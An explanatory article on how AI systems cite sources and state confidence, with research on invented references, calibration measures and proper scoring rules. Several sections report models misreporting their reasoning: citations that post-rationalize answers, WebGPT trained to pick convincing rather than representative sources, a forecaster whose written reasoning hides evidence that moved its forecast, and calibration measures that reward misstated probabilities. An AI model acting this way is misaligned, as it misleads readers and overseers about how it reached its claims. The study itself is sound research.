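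In AI-Q, extracts from single documents were wrong only 3.8% of the time, but 70.8% of the sampled sentences in notes that combined several documents had errors. Hirsch and colleagues tested two changes separately. One gave the orchestrator the extracts instead of the notes, and the other added the instruction "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations." Each change raised citation recall from about 65% to 70% without lowering the quality of the reports. The size of that gain is uncertain because the test used 50 questions and the standard errors were 3 to 4 points.

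AI-written mathematics has a similar weakness. In First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research problems, reviewers found adequate citations in only 4 of 10 solutions by GPT-6 Astra.

For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They rated more than 3,000 answers on criteria including accuracy, sourcing and context, according to ASIS International's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*. Of these answers, 45% had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major accuracy problems, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*. At least 11% of answers therefore had serious sourcing problems but no major accuracy problems. Gemini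 did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

### Invented references in published papers

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many made-up references from language models have ended up in scientific papers. The researchers searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on three preprint servers and in PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles. Some real references fail such a search because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers took the failure rate from before ChatGPT as a baseline and attributed later failures above that rate to language models.

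By August 2025, the excess was between 0.2% and 0.4% of references in three of the collections and 1.9% in SSRN, a server for social science and law. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections would contain about 147,000 invented references from 2025. The method checks only titles, so it would miss a real title with invented authors.

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that a study in *The Lancet* found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate twice as many for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. The *Lancet* count is probably lower partly because the team checked only references with a DOI or PubMed ID, standard identifiers that an invented reference may lack. Both studies show a steep rise. In the *Lancet* data, the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023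 to 1 in 277 in early 2026.

Specialists in language models also cite papers that don't exist. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found such references in nearly 300 papers from three leading conferences on language processing in 2024 and 2025. Half of those 300 papers came from the most recent conference.

Reviewers miss most of these invented references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. They also mention reports of hallucinated material in court filings and government policy documents, and they expect the problem to be worse outside science, where there are fewer indexes to check against.

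### Sources that support a claim and sources that the model used

A source can support a claim even if the model never relied on it. For example, a model that learned in training that Einstein published special relativity in 1905 may state this without using any retrieved page, then cite one that agrees. The citation will pass any check of whether the page supports the claim, but it doesn't show where the claim came from.

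Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the model relied on that document. They call it "post-rationalization" when a citation merely fits what the model already believed. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. GopherCite could also produce unfaithful citations, because it wrote its answer before the quotation. Menick and colleagues state that they did not try to guarantee that the evidence reflected the model's reason for a claim.

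An evaluator can directly test whether a model relied on a cited page by removing the page, or altering the date in it, and asking the question again. If the answer changes, the model was probably using the page. If the answer stays the same, the model did not need that page, although it may have found the same fact in another one.

Hirsch and colleagues check citations indirectly. For each sentence in an agent's output, a language model finds every passage in the agent's input that supports it, discards the passages without citations, and checks whether the rest are enough. If they aren't, the sentence relies on material with no recorded source. This test catches information that lost its citation along the way, but it can't detect a sentence that the agent wrote from memory and that happens to match a cited passage. Activity logs don't solve the problem either, because they may record what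 an agent did without showing which source supports which claim (*From Fluent to Verifiable*, 2026).

A reader who wants to know when Einstein published his theory only needs the cited source to support the date. Whether the model relied on that source matters when the reader treats citations as an account of how the model reached its conclusion. A model that settles on an answer first and then looks for support may leave out sources that disagree, and its answer may stay the same after the cited source is corrected.

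### More accurate or only more persuasive?

The WebGPT and GopherCite teams reached different conclusions about whether citing sources makes a model more truthful. Both used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out popular misconceptions. WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time, better than GPT-3 without the browser. Nakano and colleagues credit this partly to an incentive to prefer reliable sources, which came from Bing's filtering and their own instructions.

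GopherCite used whatever pages the search returned. Its answers were truthful only 22.4% of the time, compared with 31.0% for the underlying model without citations, though they were more often informative. When raters saw the same answers with the quotations, they judged 59.3% to be supported and plausible. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, for example, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues explain that few pages state that Red Bull does not make wings grow, so GopherCite would have had nothing to quote in support of a true answer. The system could score well with a false answer if it found a supporting passage. The raters' comments suggest that they noticed such answers were not literally true, so the result doesn't show that the quotations fooled them.

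Nakano and colleagues warned that citations make answers look more authoritative and could lead people to rely on those answers too much. They also saw that their training rewarded the model for picking references raters would find convincing, even if those references did not fairly represent the evidence.

The 2023 audit offers some indirect evidence on how people react. Annotators rated how helpful each answer seemed before they checked its citations. Across the four search engines, perceived helpfulness and citation precision correlated at −0.96. YouChat seemed the most helpful but had the least accurate citations, and the reverse was true of Bing Chat. Liu and colleagues think this is because some systems copied heavily from their sources. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied accurate but irrelevant statements about biological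 evolution. Copying is a safe way to score high on precision, but it made this answer less useful.

Four systems are too few to establish a general pattern, and the audit did not isolate the effect of the citations. To isolate it, researchers would have to show people the same answer with good citations, bad citations and none, then measure how much they believe it and how often they open the sources, which none of these studies did.

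Citations probably improve accuracy mainly when someone checks them, and the invented references published in journals show that often nobody does. Menick and colleagues chose short quotations over links to whole pages because readers can check them faster. A quotation helps readers see whether the source supports the claim, but they still have to judge whether the source is reliable and whether the model left out opposing evidence.

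## Getting a probability out of a model

A citation shows readers where to check a claim, but a commitment must also include the model's confidence in the claim. Suppose someone asks a model which year Einstein won the Nobel Prize in Physics, and it answers "1921". An evaluator can attach a probability to that answer in several ways, which may give different numbers. The figures in this table are invented.

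| Method | Where the number comes from | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The model gave "1921" a 70% chance before writing it | Access to the model's raw output, but almost no extra computing |
| Agreement across samples | 35 of 50 repeated answers are "1921" | 50 answers instead of one, and a way to match answers that mean the same |
| Verbalized confidence | The model writes "90%" when asked | A longer prompt and a few more words of output |
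| Words | The model writes "very likely" | A table that converts the model's words into numbers |
| Probe | A small classifier reads the model's internal activity and returns 72% | The model's weights, and many answers already marked right or wrong |

### Token probabilities and repeated answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every possible next token. In a multiple-choice test the answer is a single letter, so an evaluator can read off its probability directly. For a longer answer, the evaluator multiplies the probabilities of its tokens. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36. Every further token lowers the product, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which is 0.71 here. The geometric mean makes answers of different lengths comparable, but it is not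 the probability of any event.

Both numbers also depend on the wording. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer, but a model that is certain of it still divides its probability between them. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* by having models answer each question 50 times. They grouped the responses by meaning and used the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. This takes about 50 times as much computing as a single answer, and it can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time.

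Agreement also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its tokens. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), raising a forecasting model's temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 reduced agreement from 66% to 30%. Accuracy stayed at about 37% over most of that range, so the lower agreement did not reflect worse answers.

Token probabilities are similarly sensitive to the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models and changed only the text that preceded each answer. The answers had an average token score of 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, this change reversed which was better calibrated, the token score or the model's stated confidence. Studies that compare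 the two methods may therefore disagree only because they used different prompts.

Outsiders can't get token probabilities from many leading models. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Claude has never returned them and that Gemini stopped with version 3.1 Pro. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra returns an error when asked for them.

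### Asking for a number or a word

Verbalized confidence works with any model that can follow instructions, but the number depends on how the evaluator asks. Hsiao had models judge whether texts were faithful to their sources. When the prompt also warned Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had been overconfident in the past and told it to reason before answering, its calibration error (the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy) fell from 8.9 to 3.8 percentage points. Models from before 2025 became less accurate with the same kind of prompt.

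Models also state more confidence in an answer when it appears to be their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open-weight models the same answers, presented either as the model's earlier reply or as the user's suggestion. The models' stated percentages averaged 18 points higher for answers presented as their own. When the models chose from a scale running from "very low" to "very high", the difference was 27 points. An evaluator can reduce this bias by presenting the answer as the user's.

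Researchers haven't settled whether stated numbers are better than token probabilities. In Hsiao's tests on recent GPT models, stated confidence performed better on subjective tasks than scores based on token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the opposite for calibration in six smaller open models. For all six, asking whether an answer was correct and reading the probability of the token "true" gave a lower calibration error than a stated percentage.

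Many answers use words such as "likely" instead of numbers, so an evaluator needs a table that converts words to probabilities to score them. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds one from human ratings of 115 expressions, including "toss-up" (0.50) and "definite" (0.99). When applied to answers from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, the table separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight tests, and worse than chance in the other, which tested GPT-4o on school maths.

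Models often write "possible" when they are much surer than a person using that word would be, so Duan and colleagues made a separate table for each model that converts such words to probabilities, fitted to the model's record of right and wrong answers. If a model's "likely" answers are right 85% of the time, for example, "likely" should convert to about 0.85. Once the table exists, no repeated sampling is needed, but expressions such as "faint chance" are too rare to give stable values, so the method pulls their values towards those of similar expressions. A fixed table also gives a word the same probability in every sentence, whereas *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes earlier research in which models' reading of such words shifted with their prior beliefs about the statement, much more than people's did.

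### Calibration before and after post-training

A base model has only learned to predict text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually with example answers and rewards for answers that people prefer. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI compared the two stages on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The base model's token probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but post-training made this calibration significantly worse.

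Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the same pattern in the six open models, which came from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. On MMLU, the average calibration error rose from about 6 points for the base models to 22 points for the chat versions, although accuracy improved by about 5 points. When they ran the post-trained models without the chat format, the error was still 19 points, so most of the increase came from the training itself.

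Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation for why base models are calibrated. Training on text penalises a model for giving low probability to the words that came next. If a model gives its top answers 70% probability but they are right only 60% of the time, moving some probability away from them would lower the penalty, so training should remove the gap. This works only if the model can tell from the question alone how sure it will be, because it has to adjust its probabilities from the first word. The researchers proved that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such improvement is left, but they had to assume that real training finds the improvements that are easy to learn.

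The explanation implies that calibration can fail when developers train with other kinds of reward, or when a model reasons at length before answering. More than 650 tests on models of many sizes fit this explanation. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even the smallest. Many post-trained models were overconfident. When base models reasoned through school maths, agreement across samples understated their accuracy, because the most common answer was almost always right but made up only a weak plurality of the samples.

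In one family of models based on Mistral 7B, the version trained on example answers stayed fairly well calibrated, while the version further trained on preferences between answers did not. This suggests that the type of post-training matters. Developers can also reward calibration directly. A bad reward does not always do measurable damage. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers. Despite its title, the model's calibration error rose only from 9.7 to 10.3 points, which may be due to chance. The training was short, and the model had often resisted the planted answers before it was trained.

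For current models, most of the evidence concerns stated confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some had answers that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random and always stating 25%. These scores partly reflect knowledge, since the Brier score also rewards a model for being confidently right. On the unknowable questions, strong models tended to state 25% even though they guessed right far more often than that.

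Models can be much worse at predicting what they will manage to do. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The researchers excluded 13 that turned out to be already solved or badly posed. The model gave itself an average 62% chance of settling each of the other 87, but it settled only nine, or 10%. Picking the problems that looked easiest probably widened the gap, because it favours problems whose difficulty the model has underestimated.

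The probabilities were still useful for choosing where to start, because the model's discrimination was much better than its calibration. It settled 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it had given at least 75%, compared with 5 of the other 70.

### Probing a forecaster

A probe is a small classifier that gives a confidence without asking the model for one. It is trained to predict, from the model's internal activity, whether an answer will turn out right. Sarfati and colleagues, who work at Goodfire and Eternis, tested probes in July 2026. Goodfire studies the internals of AI models, and Eternis built the forecasters in the study.

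Their main model was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which Eternis made from Qwen3-8B using reinforcement learning. It answered questions about news events from the OpenForesight dataset, such as which court would hold a rapper's first hearing. Most prompts included news articles. The model wrote its reasoning, a short answer and a probability. A language model then judged whether the answer matched the outcome.

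The forecaster answered 302 test questions ten times each. The probe's calibration error was 4.4 points, compared with 9.3 for the stated probabilities. Forecasts that the model put at 93% were right 70% of the time, and those it put at 75% were right 44% of the time. Yet the probe was no better at separating right forecasts from wrong ones. With either method, a randomly chosen right forecast had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 76% of the time.

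The two were equally good at ranking, so converting the stated numbers, for example by reading 93% as 70%, might have closed much of the gap. The researchers tried this kind of correction in a separate maths test, on a model trained to state calibrated confidence. The corrected numbers had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe (12.5 against 14.3 points), but the probe ranked answers better.

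The probe still had an advantage, though a smaller one, on two sets of questions unlike its training data. On questions drawn from Al Jazeera, for example, its error was 14.0 points against 17.8. Probes also did well on two general-purpose models, with errors of 5.4 points against 28.7 for GLM-4.7-Flash and 10.2 against 25.5 for GLM-4.5-Air. However, the reasoning given to these probes sometimes already contained a draft answer or a probability. With those cases excluded, a clear advantage in ranking remained only for GLM-4.5-Air.

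Sarfati and colleagues then tested whether the forecaster's written reasoning reflected the evidence behind its forecasts. They removed one article at a time from the prompts for 354 questions, which gave 1,303 comparisons. In 460 of these, the stated probability moved by more than five points. In 107 of those 460 (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated runs of the same prompt, so someone reading it would not have noticed that the missing article mattered.

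That share is approximate. The researchers averaged only three answers per prompt, so some shifts may be noise, and they measured changes in the reasoning by textual similarity, which can miss a change in meaning. The model more often acknowledged using false evidence. When the researchers inserted a made-up article, the model adopted its content and cited it on 81% of 489 questions, and adopted it without mentioning it on only 2.5%.

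Even when the reasoning stayed the same, the probe's output shifted in the same direction as the stated probability in 79% of the 107 cases. The researchers call the probe a "lie detector", but the experiment shows only that the reasoning left something out, which isn't necessarily a lie.

Inserting an empty reasoning block made the larger Eternis-Forecaster 32B answer at once. On 67% of the test questions, this immediate answer matched the one it gave most often after reasoning. The share was 64% and 56% on two other sets. The model's stated confidence was nearly the same with or without reasoning, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 points on the test questions. These forecasts were thus largely fixed before the reasoning began, although a substantial minority of answers changed. The result may not hold for tasks such as mathematics, where a model has to work out the answer.

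### Reliable numbers and honest numbers

Sarfati and colleagues conclude that overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". Some other research supports this. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models form an internal estimate of confidence while answering, before anyone asks for it, and that this estimate contains more than token probabilities. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B's stated confidence captured only part of its internal confidence information. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models whose stated confidence is uninformative even though their internal signals are informative, and attributes this to a "readout failure".

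But a probe doesn't necessarily show what a model believes. Sarfati and colleagues trained theirs on which answers turned out right, so it may use clues that play no part in the model's own judgment. For example, a probe could improve its predictions just by detecting whether the articles contained the answer, because the forecaster was right at least 86% of the time when they did and only about 30% of the time when they did not.

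A stated probability can be scored without knowing how the model arrived at it. If a model gives a rate cut a 70% chance, the score is the same whether it weighed the evidence, copied a market price or lowered its number because the prompt warned against overconfidence. Good scores over many claims show that people can rely on the model's numbers for questions of that kind, but not that the model reports what it believes. Testing that requires other evidence, such as the MASK Benchmark's comparison of answers given with and without a reason to lie.

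### Long answers with many confidences

A single probability for a whole biography is ambiguous. "80%" could mean that there is an 80% chance every claim is true, or that the expected share of true claims is 80%. If each of 20 claims has a 90% chance of being true, the expected number of true claims is 18, but the chance that all 20 are true is only 12% if the errors are independent. Errors often aren't independent, because a model that confuses two people with the same name will get many claims wrong at once.

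An evaluator can instead split the text and get a confidence for each sentence or claim. Asking the model about each claim takes little compute, but its answer may not match how sure the original text sounded. Measuring agreement across samples takes more compute. Comparing 30 claims with 50 alternative biographies takes 1,500 checks, in addition to writing the biographies.

The text may also express confidence through its wording. Linguistic calibration means that how sure a claim sounds matches how often claims worded that way are true. A linguistically calibrated biography would state flatly that Einstein was born in Ulm and save "probably" for details the model is more likely to get wrong. To measure this, an evaluator has to keep each "probably" with its claim, but a program that splits the text into claims may drop it. Duan and colleagues' method averages all such expressions in an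 answer, so an answer with one "definite" claim and one "toss-up" would get about 0.75, which matches the confidence of neither claim.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider calibration for free-form text an open problem. When many answers are acceptable, researchers have not agreed on how to define the model's confidence or a correct answer. Even accurate probabilities may mislead if the wording sounds unnatural, because people interpret a model's statements much as they would a person's. Scoring claims one by one avoids some of these difficulties, but it tests the model's confidence in isolated claims, not the impression a reader gets from the whole text.

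## How a settled claim is scored

The choice of scoring formula matters because a model trained or selected on its scores will tend to state whatever probabilities score well. Under some formulas, a model does best by reporting what it believes, provided that a good score is its end goal and its forecast can't change the outcome.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Forecasters mostly use two formulas. In both, p is the probability that the model gave to the claim, and lower scores are better:

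> Brier score = (1 − p)² if the claim is true, p² if it is false
>
> logarithmic score = −ln(p) if the claim is true, −ln(1 − p) if it is false

Evaluators average either score over many claims. This Brier score runs from 0 to 1. Brier's original version added the squared gap for "no rain" to the one for "rain", so its values were twice as large. The logarithmic score has no upper limit, which makes it much harsher on confident errors:

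| Probability given to a claim that is false | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

If a model gives a false claim a probability of 99.9% instead of 90%, its Brier penalty rises by less than a quarter, but its logarithmic penalty triples. That severity makes sense where false certainty is dangerous, as with drug doses, but it also means that one claim the judge settled wrongly can outweigh a long record of good forecasts. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) limited this effect by keeping all probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%, so that no valid forecast could receive a logarithmic penalty above about 6.9.

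The forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus, another forecasting site, uses the logarithmic score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025). Tournaments build other measures from these scores, such as the Brier Index and peer scores.

### Why honesty earns the best Brier score

Suppose a model believes that a claim has probability q of being true, but reports p. Its expected Brier score is:

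> q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Suppose a model assigns probability q to a claim and reports probability p. Under the squared-error score, where lower is better, its expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term does not depend on the report, and the second is zero only when p equals q. The expected score is therefore best only when the model reports the probability it assigns. A scoring rule with this property is called strictly proper, and the logarithmic score is another example.

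Some plausible formulas give a model a lower expected penalty for misstating its confidence. If the penalty were the absolute difference between p and the outcome, rather than the square of that difference, a model with 70% confidence in a claim would have an expected penalty of 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%.

The proof compares the reports that one forecaster could make. It doesn't show which of two imperfect forecasters is better, and proper scoring rules can rank them differently. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 70%, which one forecaster puts at 90% and another at 51%. On average, the 51% forecast gets the better Brier score, while the 90% forecast gets the better spherical score, which is another proper rule. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that the rankings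 can differ however much data there is, so the evaluator has to pick a rule that suits the purpose of the forecasts.

### Separating caution from knowledge

Suppose 30 of 100 claims are true. A model that assigns each claim a 30% probability is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. A second model assigns 80% to 30 of the claims, of which 24 are true, and about 8.6% to the other 70, of which 6 are true. It is equally well calibrated but has a better Brier score, about 0.103, because it distinguishes likely claims from unlikely ones.

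The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to read this difference off a record of forecasts. His method groups the claims by stated probability and splits the Brier score into three parts:

> Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + inherent uncertainty
>
> calibration error = average of (stated probability − share true in its group)²
>
> discrimination = average of (share true in the group − base rate)²
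>
> inherent uncertainty = base rate × (1 − base rate)

The averages run over all claims, so larger groups count for more. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition* explains the parts by comparing Brier scores. The calibration error is how much the score improves when each stated probability is replaced with the share of claims in its group that turned out true. The discrimination is how much better these corrected forecasts score than a forecaster who always gives the base rate. The inherent uncertainty is the base-rate forecaster's own score.

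For the 100 claims, inherent uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The model that assigns 30% to every claim has no calibration error and no discrimination, so it scores 0.21. Brier's forecaster who wrote 30% every day scored 0.42 on the older scale, which is equivalent to 0.21 here. The informed model's discrimination is 0.3 × (0.80 − 0.30)² + 0.7 × (0.086 − 0.30)², or about 0.107. Subtracting this from 0.21 gives 0.103.

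Now suppose the informed model gives less confident probabilities for the same two groups, 60% and 20%. Its score worsens to 0.124, entirely because of calibration error, while its discrimination stays at 0.107. An evaluator can thus see that the model's forecasts carry more information than the stated probabilities suggest, and can convert 60% back to 80%. According to the meteorologists Zhu and Ebert, statistical correction can always repair calibration in principle but cannot improve discrimination.

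On this test, a well-informed model that assigns 30% to every claim gets the same scores as an uninformed one. So although good discrimination is evidence of knowledge, poor discrimination doesn't prove a lack of it.

Inherent uncertainty also makes scores from different sets of questions hard to compare. A forecaster who always gives the base rate gets a Brier score of 0.25 when half the claims are true, but 0.09 when one in ten is. A score of 0.10 would therefore be much better than that baseline on the first set and slightly worse on the second.

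The base rate can be too easy a benchmark. Siegert tested forecasts of European summer temperatures, using a score that extends the Brier score to quantities such as temperature. The forecasts' discrimination was 0.079 degrees when measured against the long-run record, but 0.043 degrees when measured against a simple prediction from the previous summer's temperature. By the same logic, a model that forecasts interest rates should have to beat a stronger benchmark than the historical frequency of cuts.

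Grouping also causes a problem when a model states many different probabilities. If every claim is in its own group, the share true in each group is either 0 or 1, so even random guesses appear to discriminate perfectly. Evaluators therefore put similar probabilities into a few bins, but Murphy's three parts then no longer add up exactly to the Brier score.

### Expected calibration error and AUROC

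Research on language models more often reports two other measures. Expected calibration error, or ECE, also sorts claims into bins by stated probability, but it averages the plain gap instead of its square:

> ECE = average over all claims of |average probability in the bin − share true in the bin|

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen true claim received a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

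Here are both measures for the 100 claims, with an absurdly overconfident model added:

| Stated probabilities | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% on every claim | 0 | 0.50 | 0.210 |
| 80% on 30 claims, 8.6% on 70 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.103 |
| 60% on the same 30, 20% on the 70 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.124 |
| 99% on the same 30, 98% on the 70 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.674 |

One model gives every claim the same probability and still has a perfect ECE. The other three give different claims different probabilities, and their AUROCs are equally good, even though one of them puts 98% on claims that are mostly false. This is because AUROC depends only on how a model ranks the claims.

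The same conflict occurs in practice. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) compared ways of attaching confidence to one model's answers to HotpotQA questions, where 63% of the answers were right. Token probabilities had the best AUROC, 0.72, but an ECE of 0.36. A probe had an ECE of 0.10, but its AUROC of 0.55 was barely above chance. The probe's Brier score, 0.24, was no better than the score from giving every answer a confidence of 63%.

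Another weakness of ECE is that it is not a proper scoring rule. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that a forecaster who always gives the base rate can get a lower ECE than one who reports the true probabilities. This happens because honest forecasts spread claims over many bins, and in small bins the share of true claims differs from the stated probability by chance.

*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) shows that a forecaster who sees each outcome before making the next forecast can even get an ECE of zero while knowingly misstating a probability in every set of three questions. Each set contains a near coin flip, an event that cannot happen, and one that is certain to happen, in that order. The forecaster says 50% on the coin flip. If the answer is yes, it also says 50% on the impossible event, and if the answer is no, it says 50% on the certain one. Exactly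 half of its 50% forecasts then come true.

Some calibration measures reward honesty when all the forecasts are made at once, including a corrected version of expected calibration error (ECE) in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025). For forecasts made one after another, *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) proves that no measure can reward honesty perfectly and still separate calibrated from uncalibrated forecasters, although a measure can come close. Standard ECE is useful for diagnosing a model but risky as a target, because a model can sometimes improve its score by misreporting its probabilities.

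### Bias, information and noise

Murphy's method shows how far stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies, but not whether a model's errors are consistently in one direction or random. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) separates these causes. Bias is a consistent tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is the part of the variation in forecasts that correlates with the outcomes, and noise is the part that doesn't.

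Their example is a forecaster who predicts whether two tosses of a fair coin will both be heads:

| What the forecaster knows or assumes | Forecasts | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the coin is fair | always 25% | 0.188 |
| Bias: believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time | always 36% | 0.200 |
| Information: has heard the result of the first toss | 0% or 50% | 0.125 |
| Noise: has heard the result of an unrelated toss and takes it for the first | 0% or 50% | 0.250 |

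The informed and the noisy forecaster give the same two numbers equally often, so only the outcomes can show that the noisy one is responding to something irrelevant. The noisy forecaster would have scored better by ignoring it and saying 25% every time.

Real forecasters' signals are hidden, so Satopää and colleagues estimate the three components statistically. They assume that signals are normally distributed, that an event happens when the sum of all relevant signals is above zero, and that each forecaster sees some of those signals mixed with irrelevant ones. The noise estimate could therefore include patterns that the model fails to describe, though in simulations the estimates were reasonably close to the true values.

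In the Good Judgment Project, thousands of people forecast world events for a US intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. A statistical model was later used to divide their forecasting error into noise, bias and missing information. For forecasts made 30 days before the answer was known, removing all noise would have cut Brier scores by roughly half, removing all bias would have cut them by about a quarter, and full information would have removed the rest. Superforecasters scored 0.08, compared with 0.19 for untrained individuals working alone, and about half of that advantage came from lower noise. Training meant to reduce bias helped almost entirely by reducing noise.

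Noise also makes forecasts too extreme, since random scatter pushes them away from the base rate, so apparent overconfidence may be inconsistency. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* found that simple averages of people's forecasts work almost entirely by reducing noise. Averaging several answers from one language model is easy and should help in the same way, but it can't remove a bias that all the answers share. Turtel and colleagues have since applied the same decomposition to language models, and found that models trained on different scoring rules reached similar Brier scores with different mixtures of bias, information and noise.

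### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose that claims of a certain kind are true 70% of the time, and that one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. When a claim is true, the better forecaster's Brier score is lower by 0.07 (0.09 against 0.16). When it is false, the better forecaster's score is higher by 0.13 (0.49 against 0.36). The average advantage is:

> 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01

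The advantage on a single claim is either +0.07 or −0.13, with a standard deviation of about 0.092. Over n independent claims, the standard error of the average is 0.092 / √n. The average advantage of 0.01 equals two standard errors when n is about 340.

Even with 340 questions, luck would leave the measured advantage below two standard errors about half the time. Reaching that threshold four times out of five takes nearly 700 questions. The number grows quickly as the forecasters' probabilities get closer, and telling 70% from 65% takes four times as many questions as telling 70% from 60%. Large differences in knowledge take far fewer questions to detect. About 25 claims like the 100 above would be enough to distinguish the informed model from the one that always assigns 30%.

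These numbers are based on the assumption that the questions are independent. Ten questions about one central bank may all depend on the same inflation figure, in which case they provide little more evidence than one question. Satopää and colleagues compare this to an exam in which the answer to one question hints at the answer to another. Witkowski and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which every question is a copy of the first and asking more adds no evidence.

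### Prizes that go only to the winner

The proof that honest reporting is the best strategy assumes that forecasters want to maximize their expected score. In a contest with one prize, they want to finish first instead. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event is 80% likely and one who believes it is 90% likely. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event does not happen, which by their own estimate has a 20% chance. If they report 95% instead, they win whenever the event happens, which raises their estimated chance of winning to 80%.

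People exploit this. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball games, run by the data science site Kaggle, said he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the submission most likely to win a prize. Satopää and colleagues found that superforecasters became more biased than ordinary teams about ten days before questions closed. They suspect that some were rounding small probabilities down to zero to move up the rankings, but they can't be sure of the motive. A developer who enters many models in a competition and advertises only the best one has a similar reason to prefer bold forecasts.

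Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner by a fixed rule can always make honesty strictly the best policy. Their repair is a lottery. With n forecasters, each one's chance of the prize is:

> 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

Here the score is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. Because a forecaster's chance of winning now rises linearly with a proper score, forecasters again maximize their expected chance of winning by reporting what they believe. In the example, the forecaster who believes 80% expects a 50.5% chance of winning if they report 80% and a 49.4% chance if they report 95%.

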